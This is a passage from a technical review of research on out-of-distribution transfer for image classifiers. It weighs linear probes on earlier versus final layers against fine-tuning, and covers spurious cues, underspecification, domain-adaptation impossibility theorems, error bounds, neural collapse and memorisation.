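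Both methods used only ID data for training and for choosing settings on a validation set. Shifted data was used only for the final evaluation. Because the layer was also fixed in advance, this is strict zero-shot transfer and a cleaner test than most in this literature. The experiments covered six training datasets and ten shifts, including sketches to photographs and paintings, North American satellite images to African and European ones, and ImageNet to ImageNet-R.

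| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID average | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Shifted average | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| DomainNet, trained on sketches | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| STL, trained on CIFAR-10 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1, trained on CIFAR-10 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

Fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on five of the six ID datasets, but linear probing was more accurate on eight of the ten shifted ones. The two exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose images were deliberately collected to resemble the original data.

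Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a simple model in which an input x has features Bx and the prediction is v·Bx, where B is a matrix and v is the final classifier. Gradient descent changes B only in the directions that the training inputs span. The features of inputs in other directions stay the same, while v adapts to the changed features.

A small example shows how fine-tuning can damage a pretrained feature. Suppose the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has produced the ideal single feature, x₁ + x₂. In the training data, x₂ is always 0. A linear probe leaves the feature unchanged and learns to multiply it by a weight v = 2, which is correct for every input. Fine-tuning from v = 0 increases both v and the feature's weight on x₁, until v is about 1.25 and the feature is about 1.6x₁ + x₂. The prediction is then 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is correct on the training data but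 wrong whenever x₂ is not 0.

If v had started at 2, the training error would have been zero and the feature would not have changed. This is the idea behind the method in the last column of the table. Kumar and colleagues first train a probe and then fine-tune the whole network from that starting point, which gave the best average on both ID and shifted data.

They checked the explanation on Living-17, a dataset of animal photographs whose shifted images show different species of the same kinds of animal. Fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. This small difference is in the predicted direction. Probing before fine-tuning reduced both distances to about 0.001. Stopping the fine-tuning early did not fix the problem. Even when they used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning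 averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for probing.

Linear probing's advantage over fine-tuning depends on good pretrained features. With a weaker pretrained network on Living-17, fine-tuning scored 71% on shifted data, compared with 66% for linear probing. The theory also assumes that pretraining covered inputs like the shifted ones. Pretraining may have included photographs of paintings, for example, even if the probe's training data did not, so "zero-shot" here refers only to the probe's training.

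Kumar and colleagues did not test earlier layers, so their results cannot show that the last layer is the best place for a probe. They do show that a poor result from the last layer of a fine-tuned network need not mean that last layers transfer badly in general. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the features more useful, but they trained their classifier on the test domain, which Kumar and colleagues did not do. The two findings are compatible because fine-tuning can add information about a task while making a rule learned on ID data less reliable on shifted data.

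### The reply from few-shot tests

If the last layer contains everything needed, a probe trained on shifted data should do as well there as on any earlier layer. Uselis and Oh tested this by training probes on shifted data at every layer. They used half of the shifted data for Colored MNIST and the corrupted CIFAR images, and group-balanced held-out images for MultiCelebA. They chose the layer by oracle selection.

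In ResNets, the best earlier layer beat the last by 16.8 points on Colored MNIST, 6.3 on CIFAR-10C, 1.6 on CIFAR-100C and 6.3 on MultiCelebA. In vision transformers, it beat the last layer by only 1.1 points on Colored MNIST and 1.3 on CIFAR-10C, and was 0.2 points worse on CIFAR-100C. The ResNet results are strong evidence against a general claim that the last layer is enough, but the transformer results are close to what we would expect if the claim were true.

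Waterbirds and CelebA support the second view more clearly. When the probes were trained on all the balanced held-out data, the last layer scored 92.9% on Waterbirds and the best earlier layer scored 93.0%. On CelebA, the scores were 88.6% and 89.7%. Balanced data removed almost all of the advantage that ID-trained probes had on an earlier layer, so the last layer had not lost the information. On MultiCelebA, the earlier layer's gain over the last layer was larger, at 3.2 points. This comparison did not use the test data to choose a layer.

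Uselis and Oh also argue that training on earlier layers takes less shifted data. When they trained on at most 3% of the balanced data, earlier layers beat the last layer by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. This shows that earlier layers can be easier to learn from. But they used the rest of the balanced data to choose the layer and settings, so the experiment doesn't show that someone with only a handful of labelled shifted images would get these gains.

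Two controls address other explanations for the few-shot results. To test whether the last layer contains the same information in a form that a linear probe cannot use, Uselis and Oh trained small non-linear probes with one hidden layer of 512 units. On CIFAR-10C, accuracy from the last layer of ResNet-18 rose only from 70.3% to 71.0%, while the best earlier layer stayed at 75.7%. In the vision transformer, the last layer fell from 74.7% to 74.5%, and the best earlier layer rose from 76.0% to 77.1%. A slightly more flexible probe therefore did not close the gap between the last layer and the best earlier layer.

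The second control compressed every layer to 512 features. On CIFAR-10C, layer 6 kept most of its lead over the last layer, but layer 5's lead fell from 4.4 points to 1.5, so the number of features explains much of its advantage. Both controls used only few-shot probes.

The choice of step within a transformer block matters as well as depth. In a November 2026 study of 270 pairs of vision transformers and datasets, Odonnat and colleagues found oracle gains of up to 10 points over the usual location at the end of the network. Choosing among the steps within a block helped at least as much as choosing among blocks.

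### What is left without shifted data or group labels

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with group-labelled data should use it to train a better classifier, not just to choose settings. This does not help someone without such data. Retraining the last layer on equally skewed data brings no reliable gain, and balancing the training data requires knowing the cue. Even then, there is no balanced subset if every waterbird in the training set is over water.

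People who hold the second view can still recommend a plain probe on a well-pretrained network, as Kumar and colleagues used, or a better way of fitting the probe. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard fitting favours features with a large variance. When several linear classifiers separate the training examples, logistic regression tends towards the one with the smallest weights. A feature with a variance of 25 needs only a fifth of the weight of a feature with a variance of 1 to have the same effect on the score, so its squared weight is 25 times smaller. If the spurious cue has the larger variance, the probe will rely on it too much.

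Whitening the features before fitting removes this bias without group labels or knowledge of the shift. Holstege and colleagues tested it on 1,000 simulated examples with a real feature, a spurious feature at five times the scale, and many noise features. The spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time in training and 50% in the test. The whitened probe was almost perfect, even on its worst group, as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. Whitening also improved robustness on standard benchmarks.

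Their theorem covers the harder case, with more noise features than examples. As both numbers grow, the weight on the real feature approaches

(1 + σ² − ρ²) / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)

and the weight on the spurious feature, multiplied by its scale, approaches

ρσ² / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)

where σ² is the noise in each feature and ρ is the correlation between the spurious cue and the label. With the simulation's values, σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.8, these are about 0.97 and 0.02, so the probe relies almost entirely on the real feature. But whitening can do this only because some training examples contradict the cue. As ρ approaches 1, both expressions approach 0.50, and the probe relies on the real feature and the spurious one equally.

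## The view that in-distribution data cannot settle the matter at any layer

Suppose every waterbird in a training set is over water and every landbird is over land. A probe that classifies by bird and one that classifies by background will then agree on every training image and on every held-out image from the same source. Sceptics point out that neither more data of this kind nor a different layer will distinguish the two probes. Preferring the bird probe therefore requires an assumption about how future images will differ from these.

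### A worked example with two cues

The argument also applies when the cues are imperfect. In a simplified Colored MNIST with two equally common labels, an image's shape and colour each point to one of the labels, and the two cues make errors independently. Shape is correct 75% of the time in all data. Colour is correct 90% of the time in training, 50% if a shift makes it unrelated to the label, and 10% if a shift reverses the link.

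Out of 1,000 training images, both cues are right on 675 and both are wrong on 25. They disagree on the other 300, and colour is right on 225 of those. A probe that can read both cues should therefore follow colour whenever they disagree. If we write each cue as +1 or −1, depending on the label it points to, the score with the lowest expected cross-entropy is

1.10 × shape + 2.20 × colour

Each cue's weight is the logarithm of the odds that the cue is right, which is ln(0.75/0.25) for shape and ln(0.90/0.10) for colour. Colour has twice the weight, so it always decides the prediction, and shape affects only how confident the probe is.

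| Probe | Cross-entropy in training | Accuracy in training | Colour unrelated to label | Colour reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.56 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only | 0.33 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Both cues, best weights for training data | 0.28 | 90% | 50% | 10% |

The colour probe would score 15 points higher than the shape probe on held-out in-distribution data, but 65 points lower if the link between colour and label reversed. If shape were also right 90% of the time in training, each cue would be right on half of the images where they disagree, so there would be no basis in the data for choosing between them.

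Knowing that the training data came from several sources does not help unless someone recorded which source each example came from. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with two cues that are right 75% and 85% of the time in a pooled dataset. The first cue could be right 75% of the time in both sources, while the second is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Or the second cue could be stable at 85%, while the first is right 70% of the time in one source and 80% in the other. Both cases produce the same pooled data, so no method can identify the stable cue from those data alone.

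Lin and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that the stable features and some independent noise produce the label, and that the inputs mix stable and spurious features without losing information. Under these assumptions, any pooled distribution could also have come from a different process in which at least one of the spurious features is stable.

### What an earlier layer would have to change

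These calculations don't depend on the layer. Suppose a linear probe can read both cues exactly at layer l, so that a_l · r_l(x) gives shape and b_l · r_l(x) gives colour for some vectors a_l and b_l. A probe with weights 1.10a_l + 2.20b_l then computes the best score. If the representation contains no other information about the label, no probe on any layer can do better on the training distribution. With enough data and no penalty on the weights, probes on all such layers will make the same predictions, and will predict the label that colour indicates when the cues conflict.

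An earlier layer can change the outcome only if colour is harder to read there than shape, for example because the layer blurs colour. If a probe reads colour correctly with probability q, and its mistakes are random, its reading agrees with the training label with probability 0.1 + 0.8q. For this to fall below shape's 75%, the probe would have to misread colour in more than about 19% of images while still reading shape perfectly. If it also misread shape in 10% of images, it would have to misread colour in more than 25%.

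The other way is through the size of the features. Suppose shape takes the values ±α at some layer and colour ±β, and training penalises the sum of the squared weights. Under a very strong penalty, shape and colour contribute to the score in proportion to 0.5α² and 0.8β², where 0.5 and 0.8 are their correlations with the label. Shape contributes more if α is more than about 1.26 times β. A weaker penalty requires a larger ratio, and without a penalty no ratio is large enough. A fair comparison of layers therefore needs the same regularisation at each one, since the effect of a stronger penalty can look like an effect of depth. Whitening, which helped when the real feature was the better predictor, would not help here because it removes any scale advantage shape has.

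*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) measured how easily linear probes could read shape, texture and colour in the upper layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50. The probes were trained on labels for each feature, so the study tested what the layers contained, not whether probes transfer. Colour was the easiest to read even before training, when a probe could read it perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. When shape and colour predicted the training label equally well, colour was still almost perfectly readable after training, but shape was harder to read at two of AlexNet's layers than before training. Colour was therefore easier to read than shape in these layers, while a shape probe needs shape to be easier to read than colour.

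However, Hermann and Lampinen also found cases where an easily extracted feature suppressed a more predictive one that was harder to extract. Ease of extraction can therefore outweigh predictive strength, so a layer where the stable cue is easier to extract would help the probe.

### Equal ID accuracy, different results on shifted data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out in-distribution data, as can happen when two cues are equally good. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, where the classifier with the best in-distribution accuracy has to use the spurious cue, as with the colour cue that is right 90% of the time. If structural conflict were the only problem, repeated training runs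 should all fail in much the same way.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, and tested them on corrupted images not used in training. Accuracy on ordinary images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across copies. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on corrupted ones. A much larger pretrained network, fine-tuned 30 times, reached 46.2% accuracy on low-contrast images, compared with 9.1% for ResNet-50, but its standard deviation there was still 1.9 points, against 0.1 on ordinary images.

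Those experiments involved training or fine-tuning whole networks, but D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in linear models, which are closer to probes. They built 1,000 models to predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants fall into clusters whose members almost always occur together, so each model used a different variant to represent each cluster. The models did about equally well on new people from the mostly British population used for training, but their performance varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the models' scores on the two groups was only 0.135.

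They also analysed a linear model on top of a frozen layer with random weights, which is in effect a probe on an untrained network. The analysis assumes that:

- the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere;
- the correct answer is a linear function of the input;
- the numbers of examples, features and input dimensions all grow in fixed proportion;
- when many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, training picks the smallest.

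Two different random layers then give the same in-distribution error. But a small shift designed against one layer can roughly triple its error while hardly changing the other's.

Underspecification does not rule out an advantage for earlier layers. Probes on two layers may have the same ID accuracy but perform very differently on shifted data. The probe on the earlier layer may be better, but one could not tell this from their ID accuracy.

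### What the impossibility theorems assume

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider a learner with more information than an ID-trained probe has. It receives labelled examples from a source distribution and unlabelled examples from the target distribution on which it will be tested. They examine three conditions that might make success possible:

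- Covariate shift means that the probability of each label, given the input, is the same in the source and the target.
- Similar inputs means that any region where two of the available classifiers disagree is about equally common in both distributions.
- A good joint classifier means that at least one available classifier has a low error on both distributions.

They prove that covariate shift plus either of the other conditions is not enough. For any learner and any amount of data, some target labelling satisfies both conditions but gives the learner an error of at least 50%, with probability at least one half.

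The theorem for covariate shift with similar inputs requires a set of inputs much larger than the number of points that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers on an infinite set of inputs meet this condition. The theorem for covariate shift with a good joint classifier requires a region of inputs where the classifiers' positive areas are nested, like the areas below different cut-offs on a line. Ben-David and colleagues note that this theorem also extends to linear classifiers.

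The first proof uses points on a very fine grid. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered points, which are either all labelled 0 or all labelled 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no point belongs to both distributions. The learner gets the same data in both cases, and its errors in the two cases must add up to 100%, so its error is at least 50% in at least one of them.

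If the inputs are similar and a good joint classifier exists, learning is possible even without covariate shift. But labelled ID data cannot show that a good joint classifier exists, because its error on the target depends on the target's labels. Stronger assumptions may not make the problem practical. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* describes cases where the number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, though most of the examples can be unlabelled ones from the target.

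The grid argument applies to any layer that keeps the odd and even points apart. A layer that gave neighbouring points the same representation would force a probe to treat them alike, which helps if they have the same label and does harm if they don't. Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, work out exactly when a representation is safe in this sense. They imagine a learner with unlimited source data and judge a representation by the worst classifier that is still optimal on the source. Their main theorem has these assumptions:

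- inputs, labels and representations take discrete values;
- each input has a single best prediction, which is the same in every domain;
- every domain includes inputs for each of the possible best predictions;
- any pair of domains can serve as source and target;
- the representation can take at least as many values as there are best predictions, of which there are at least two.

Under these assumptions, a representation is optimal if and only if it meets two conditions. A single classifier must be able to predict as well as possible from it in every domain, and the same set of representation values must occur in every domain. A classifier trained on the source then does as well on the target as one trained on the target. Checking the first condition requires target labels, and checking the second requires at least target inputs.

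Ruan and colleagues also prove that no method of choosing a representation from source data alone can be reliably better than a constant representation, which is the same for every input. For every target domain where the chosen representation does better than the constant, there are others where it does worse. The proof measures error as the share of wrong predictions. It assumes that the source has a single most common label and leaves at least two possible inputs unseen, and that the target domain where the chosen representation does better consists of unseen inputs and includes every label.

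Neither result covers the two-cue example, where the best prediction for an image can change. The second also doesn't describe Waterbirds well, because a few Waterbirds training images contradict the background cue. The gains that Uselis and Oh found on Waterbirds are therefore compatible with the theorems, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the training data contain no counterexamples.

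### When better ID accuracy means worse transfer

The colour probe in the two-cue example gains ID accuracy but transfers less well. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for this kind of trade-off in practice. Their main test used Camelyon17, a set of tumour-labelled tissue images from several hospitals. They froze ten trained DenseNet-121 networks and refitted the last layer of each on ID data, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data. This produced 1,000 last-layer probes.

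Within nearly every network, probes that trained for longer had slightly higher ID accuracy and lower accuracy on shifted data. The range of ID accuracies was narrow, so Teney and colleagues also trained probes in sets of 24, with a penalty that pushed each one to use different features. Among these, accuracy on shifted data first rose with ID accuracy and then fell. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns by comparing too narrow a range of models. The trade-off disappeared when they plotted only the ordinary probes with ten passes of training and put all ten networks on the same graph.

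They found inverse patterns of varying strength on four of five further datasets. On Waterbirds the pattern appeared both in fine-tuned networks and in linear probes on a frozen, ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. On CivilComments it was clear in fine-tuned language models but minimal in linear probes. None of these experiments compared layers, but they show that the probe with the highest ID accuracy can transfer worse than another probe.

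Their theorem shows how this can happen in linear regression. The label y is a weighted sum of stable features plus noise, with the same weights in all data. Each spurious feature equals y plus noise whose strength α differs between the ID and shifted data. The noise must be symmetric around zero, with nonzero variance and few extreme values, and a technical condition rules out features that contribute nothing. Adding a spurious feature then always lowers the ID error, but raises the error on shifted data if that feature's α² changes by more than a threshold that depends on the other features.

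### Real shifts are not adversarial

The impossibility theorems let the worst case depend on the learner, but real shifts, such as a hospital's change of scanner, are not chosen to defeat a particular probe. Ben-David and colleagues themselves say that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that many studies find in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rising together, which they associate with mild shifts such as ImageNet to ImageNetV2. They expect the link to weaken, and sometimes reverse, as the shift grows and more features become misleading, but they call this ordering by size of shift informal and say it is hard to estimate how common reversals are.

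Training may also leave the layers with a useful bias. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) tested ImageNet-trained networks on cue-conflict images. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, linear probes identified shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%, although the network itself classified mostly by texture. Shape became harder to read in the later, fully connected layers. This pattern could favor probing an earlier layer if shape is the stable cue. In ResNet-50, however, texture was easier to read than shape just before the final averaging step (80.9% versus 66.2%). These probes were trained on the cue-conflict images, so the results do not show which cue a probe trained only on in-distribution data would use.

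A bias towards shape helps only when shape is the stable cue. Lin and colleagues tested this by making a reversed version of Colored MNIST, in which colour is stable and shape is spurious. They used a method that guesses from an ordinary classifier's behaviour how to group the training examples, then looks for features that are stable across those groups. It scored 67.2% on shifted data from Colored MNIST but 17.8% on the reversed version, where it still relied on shape. Ordinary training scored 14.5% on Colored MNIST and 80.1% on the reversed version. Invariant risk minimisation, which was given the true groups, scored 66.4% and 84.7%.

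Shape may well be a more reliable cue than texture for photographs of everyday objects, which usually keep their shape when the lighting or background changes. This is less clear for tissue images, where texture can be part of the diagnosis. The choice of an earlier layer therefore has to be justified for a particular class of shifts, such as new backgrounds or new hospitals, by testing several shifts of that class. Good results would make it reasonable to expect the probe to work on the next background or hospital, but would not guarantee it.

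## Why an earlier layer might be less disturbed by a shift

Uselis and Oh propose that their results occur because a shift changes the features of intermediate layers less than those of the last layer. If shifted images produce much the same features as ID images, a classifier fitted to one set should also work on the other. They also suggest a different explanation, that the last layer is affected most by memorised minority examples. If memorisation is the cause, fitting the probe to images that weren't used to train the network might fix the problem at the last layer, and there would be less reason to use an earlier one.

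### An error bound for each layer

A theorem from 2010 gives a limit on how badly a classifier can do on shifted data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved it in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, and Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, apply it to the output of a chosen layer. For a yes-or-no linear probe on layer l, the bound is

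error on shifted data ≤ error on ID data + d_l + λ_l

Any two linear probes on the layer disagree at some rate on ID data and at some rate on shifted data. The distance d_l is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of probes. The joint error λ_l is the lowest sum of ID error and shifted error that any single probe on the layer can achieve.

We call the probe with the lowest total error the joint probe. On shifted data, our probe can be wrong only where the joint probe is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree on shifted data at most d_l more often than on ID data, and on ID data they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

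Waterbirds shows how large the distance can be. Suppose one linear probe on a layer reads the bird perfectly and another reads the background perfectly. They disagree on 240 of the 4,795 training images (5%) and on half of the test images, so d_l is at least 0.45. A layer can get below 0.45 only by making the bird or the background harder to read. Losing the background would help, but losing the bird would raise the joint error. If a layer gave every image the same features, the distance would be 0, but with equally common labels every probe would be wrong half the time on both sets, so the joint error would be 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that making the two sets of representations alike cannot help if the best shared classifier is bad.

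| Term | Usual change with depth | Data needed to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| ID error | Falls | Labelled ID data |
| Distance, d_l | Can rise or fall for linear probes | Unlabelled ID and shifted data |
| Joint error, λ_l | Can rise or fall, and rises where a layer discards relevant information | Labelled ID and shifted data |

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) notes that the distance can be estimated from unlabelled samples. Estimating the joint error requires labels for the shifted data. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) warns that it is unclear whether there is any limit on how much the label for a given representation can differ between ID and shifted data.

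Chuang and colleagues prove that depth involves a trade-off when the classifier is all the layers after a split at layer i, rather than a probe. A later split leaves a less flexible classifier, so the distance cannot increase. However, their version of the bound has an extra term for the complexity of the layers before the split, and this term cannot decrease as the split moves later. They also trained networks to make the features of two datasets alike at a chosen layer. As they moved that layer deeper, the error on the second dataset first fell and then rose. The choice of layer changed the error by up to 19.5 percentage points for a shift from plain handwritten digits to digits on colourful backgrounds. This supports the idea that a middle layer can be best, but the networks were trained on unlabelled shifted images, which is very different from attaching a probe to a frozen network.

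The trade-off does not hold for linear probes in general, because a linear probe on a late layer is usually not a linear function of an earlier layer's features. The last two layers of a ResNet are an exception. Layer 8 only averages the output of layer 7 over positions, so every linear probe on layer 8 is also a linear probe on layer 7. The distance at layer 7 must therefore be at least as large as at layer 8. But ID-trained probes did better on layer 7 than on layer 8 in Waterbirds, so a smaller distance in this sense cannot be the reason. The joint error is also unlikely to be the reason, because the probes that Uselis and Oh trained on balanced held-out images, with oracle selection, scored 94.0% and 93.9% on the two layers.

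The bound is also too loose to rank layers. Chuang and colleagues used it, without the joint error, to predict the error of ordinary networks on new datasets. The predictions were off by an average of 45 percentage points for digits and 28 for photographs of objects, and they tended to be too high. A low bound guarantees a low error, but a high bound is little help in predicting which probe will fail.

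### How far the features move

Uselis and Oh measured the effect of a shift on the features directly, in two ways. Their sensitivity score compares the training and test images of a single group g, such as blond men in CelebA. Let dist_l(A, B) be the average squared distance between the layer-l representations of an image from set A and one from set B, over all pairs. The score is

sens_l = |1 − dist_l(train_g, test_g) / dist_l(train_g, train_g)|

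A score of 0 means that test images are, on average, as far from the training images as the training images are from each other. Suppose a layer has a single feature, with values 0 and 2 for two training images and 1 and 3 for two test images. The average squared distance within the training set, counting each image's distance of 0 from itself, is (0 + 4 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2. The average squared distance between training and test images is (1 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3, so the score is |1 − 3/2| = 0.5.

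In CelebA and MultiCelebA, minority groups had higher scores than majority groups, especially at deeper layers. The groups' scores were often low and close together at intermediate layers, but the minority groups' scores were much higher at the last layer. In a two-dimensional projection of the features, the training and test images of one minority group were also furthest apart at the last layer.

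For their other measure, they sort each feature's values into 40 bins and compute the total variation distance between the ID and shifted images. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets' shares in each bin. For example, if a feature is low for 70% of ID images and high for 30%, but splits evenly on shifted images, the distance is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. They average this distance over all the features in the layer.

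For the group datasets, this average distance was generally lower at intermediate layers than at the last one, and it differed less between common and rare groups. On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, the distance was fairly similar across layers, though usually a little lower at intermediate ones. Layers with a larger distance tended to have lower accuracy on corrupted images.

### Why low sensitivity is weak evidence

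A layer can look stable because most of what it encodes is irrelevant. The average squared distance between two sets is the sum of the spread of each set around its own average and the squared distance between the averages. The sensitivity score is therefore

|spread of test − spread of training + (distance between averages)²| / (2 × spread of training)

In the example above, both spreads are 1 and the averages are 1 apart, which again gives 0.5. If a second feature varies widely for reasons unrelated to the label, such as the angle of the face, and has a spread of 100 in both sets, the score falls to about 0.005. The useful feature has still moved just as far, so a probe that relies on it will make the same mistakes. Early layers keep a lot of detail about position, lighting and pose, so low scores there are unsurprising.

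The score can also miss a large change. If every test image in the example had a value of 2, the score would be 0, even though all the test values would be at one end of the training range.

Measuring features one at a time can miss a different problem, a change in how a feature relates to the label. In the simplified Colored MNIST with two equally common labels, one feature might encode shape and another colour. Each feature indicates either label half the time, both before and after the shift, so the total variation distance is 0 for both. But a probe that relies on colour still fails, because the shift reverses the link between colour and label.

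Small samples add noise to the distance, and Uselis and Oh used only 40 images per group for MultiCelebA. If a feature's values were spread evenly over the 40 bins, two random samples of 40 images from the same source would have a distance of about 0.5. With the 10,000 images used for each CIFAR comparison, the distance would be less than 0.04.

The more serious problem is that the group measurements may not capture a shift at all. In Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiCelebA, only the mix of groups shifts. Training and test images of blond men, for example, come from much the same source. If the network had seen neither set, their features should differ only by chance at every layer. A large difference at the last layer therefore suggests that the network represents images it trained on differently from new ones, which is a sign of memorisation. If training squeezed the two training images to 0.9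 and 1.1 while new images stayed at 0 and 2, the averages would match but the formula would give a score of 49.5.

The CIFAR comparison avoids this problem because the network was trained on neither the clean validation images nor the corrupted ones. It is therefore better evidence that corruption disturbs the last layer more, although the difference between layers is small. The link between this disturbance and accuracy is a correlation across a handful of layers, and many other things that change with depth, such as the number of features and the amount of positional detail, could also explain it. A stronger test would remove the most sensitive features from the last layer and check whether a new probe trained on in-distribution data then did better on corrupted images.

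### Neural collapse

Another proposed reason for the last layer's weakness is neural collapse, in which the last-layer features of each class gather around a single point late in training. The standard measure is

NC1 = (1/K) trace(Σ_W Σ_B†)

where K is the number of classes, Σ_W describes how features vary around their own class average, Σ_B describes how the class averages vary around the overall average, and † marks a generalised inverse. NC1 approaches 0 as the classes collapse.

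Collapse could hurt a probe by removing differences within a class. If the network mapped every image exactly to one of the class points, a probe could only assign a label to each point, so it could not correct an image mapped to the wrong point. In the related tunnel effect, later layers compress classes that earlier layers have already separated.

To compare layers, Uselis and Oh used a simpler measure from *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021). For two classes it is

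(variance of class 1 + variance of class 2) / (2 × squared distance between their averages)

Two classes with a variance of 1 each and averages 2 apart score 2/8 = 0.25. If the variances shrink to 0.04, the score falls to 0.01. Uselis and Oh averaged this score over all pairs of classes in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The last layer was the most collapsed, including on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C.

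This result is hard to interpret as a cause of failure. A low score means that classes are compact and far apart, which is normally good for a classifier. From the score alone, we would expect the last layer to do best on corrupted images, but probes on earlier layers did better. The score counts variation in every direction, including directions that a linear probe can ignore, so it may exaggerate how mixed up the classes are at earlier layers.

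Other research does connect collapse with poor transfer. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes several settings where more collapse on the training set went with worse performance on test data and new tasks. It concludes that collapse is mainly a result of optimisation on the training set. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares two parts of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, an encoder and a more collapsed block called the projector. The projector had a lower error on ImageNet (12.6% against 15.5%) but a much higher average error on eight other datasets (66.4% against 41.9%). Most of those datasets have different classes, such as kinds of flower or aircraft, so a classifier would need labelled examples of them. The comparison therefore measures what information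 the features retain, and does not test whether a rule learned on ID data still works on shifted data.

Collapse is even less likely to explain the large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA. Hill and colleagues trained networks on these datasets for more than three times the usual number of steps, and NC1 still did not approach 0. Its values on training and held-out images also stayed within a factor of ten of each other. These networks were far from full collapse, where all differences within a class disappear, though their last layer may still be more collapsed than the layers before it.

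### Memorised training images as a rival explanation

The ID-trained probes learned from the same images as the network. Large networks can classify all of these images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset, by memorising their details without learning a rule that works for new waterbirds on land.

Training a new last-layer probe then does little to reduce its reliance on the background. The memorised images already lie close to the other waterbirds in the last layer's feature space, so a probe that has learned to recognise waterbirds on water also classifies them correctly. In cross-entropy training with two classes, an example's contribution to the weight update is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. If p is 0.99 for all 56 images, their combined contribution is 0.56, less than the 0.8 from one similar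 image with p = 0.2. At an earlier layer, a probe that relies on the background may still misclassify the same images as landbirds. They would then produce large errors, and training would make the probe rely more on the bird.

Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) tested part of this explanation in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*. In one version, they trained a network on all the training data and then retrained its last layer on the same data. In another, they trained it on 70% of the data and retrained the last layer on the other 30%. Both versions used group labels and gave extra weight to whichever group had the highest loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

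| Data used to retrain the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 69.8 | 44.4 | 66.0 | 63.2 |
| Examples the network had seen | 75.2 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Examples the network had not seen | 89.6 | 90.6 | 77.9 | 68.6 |

Examples the network had not trained on were much more useful for refitting the last layer on every dataset except CivilComments. On Waterbirds, a random 30% of the training set contains only about 17 waterbirds on land, but these helped more when held out than all 56 did after the network had trained on them. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' result on CelebA, where minority-group examples were more useful for refitting the last layer if they had been left out of the network's training.

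Memorisation favours an earlier layer, though, only if it happens mostly near the end of the network, and researchers disagree about whether it does. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) finds that networks trained on randomly labelled data memorise it abruptly in the final layers, while the early layers hardly change. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion from an experiment with mislabelled examples. The researchers reset one layer at a time and retrained it on only correctly labelled examples, keeping the other layers frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled examples the wrong labels it had memorised, so the frozen layers must have contained the information needed to do so. Both studies used wrong or random labels, whereas a waterbird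 on land is correctly labelled but unusual.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorisation of minority groups to a small set of neurons. Interfering with these neurons greatly lowered accuracy on minority groups but hardly affected majority groups. Memorisation need not destroy useful information. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), networks were trained on data with some labels shuffled, but the true labels could still be recovered from their layers.

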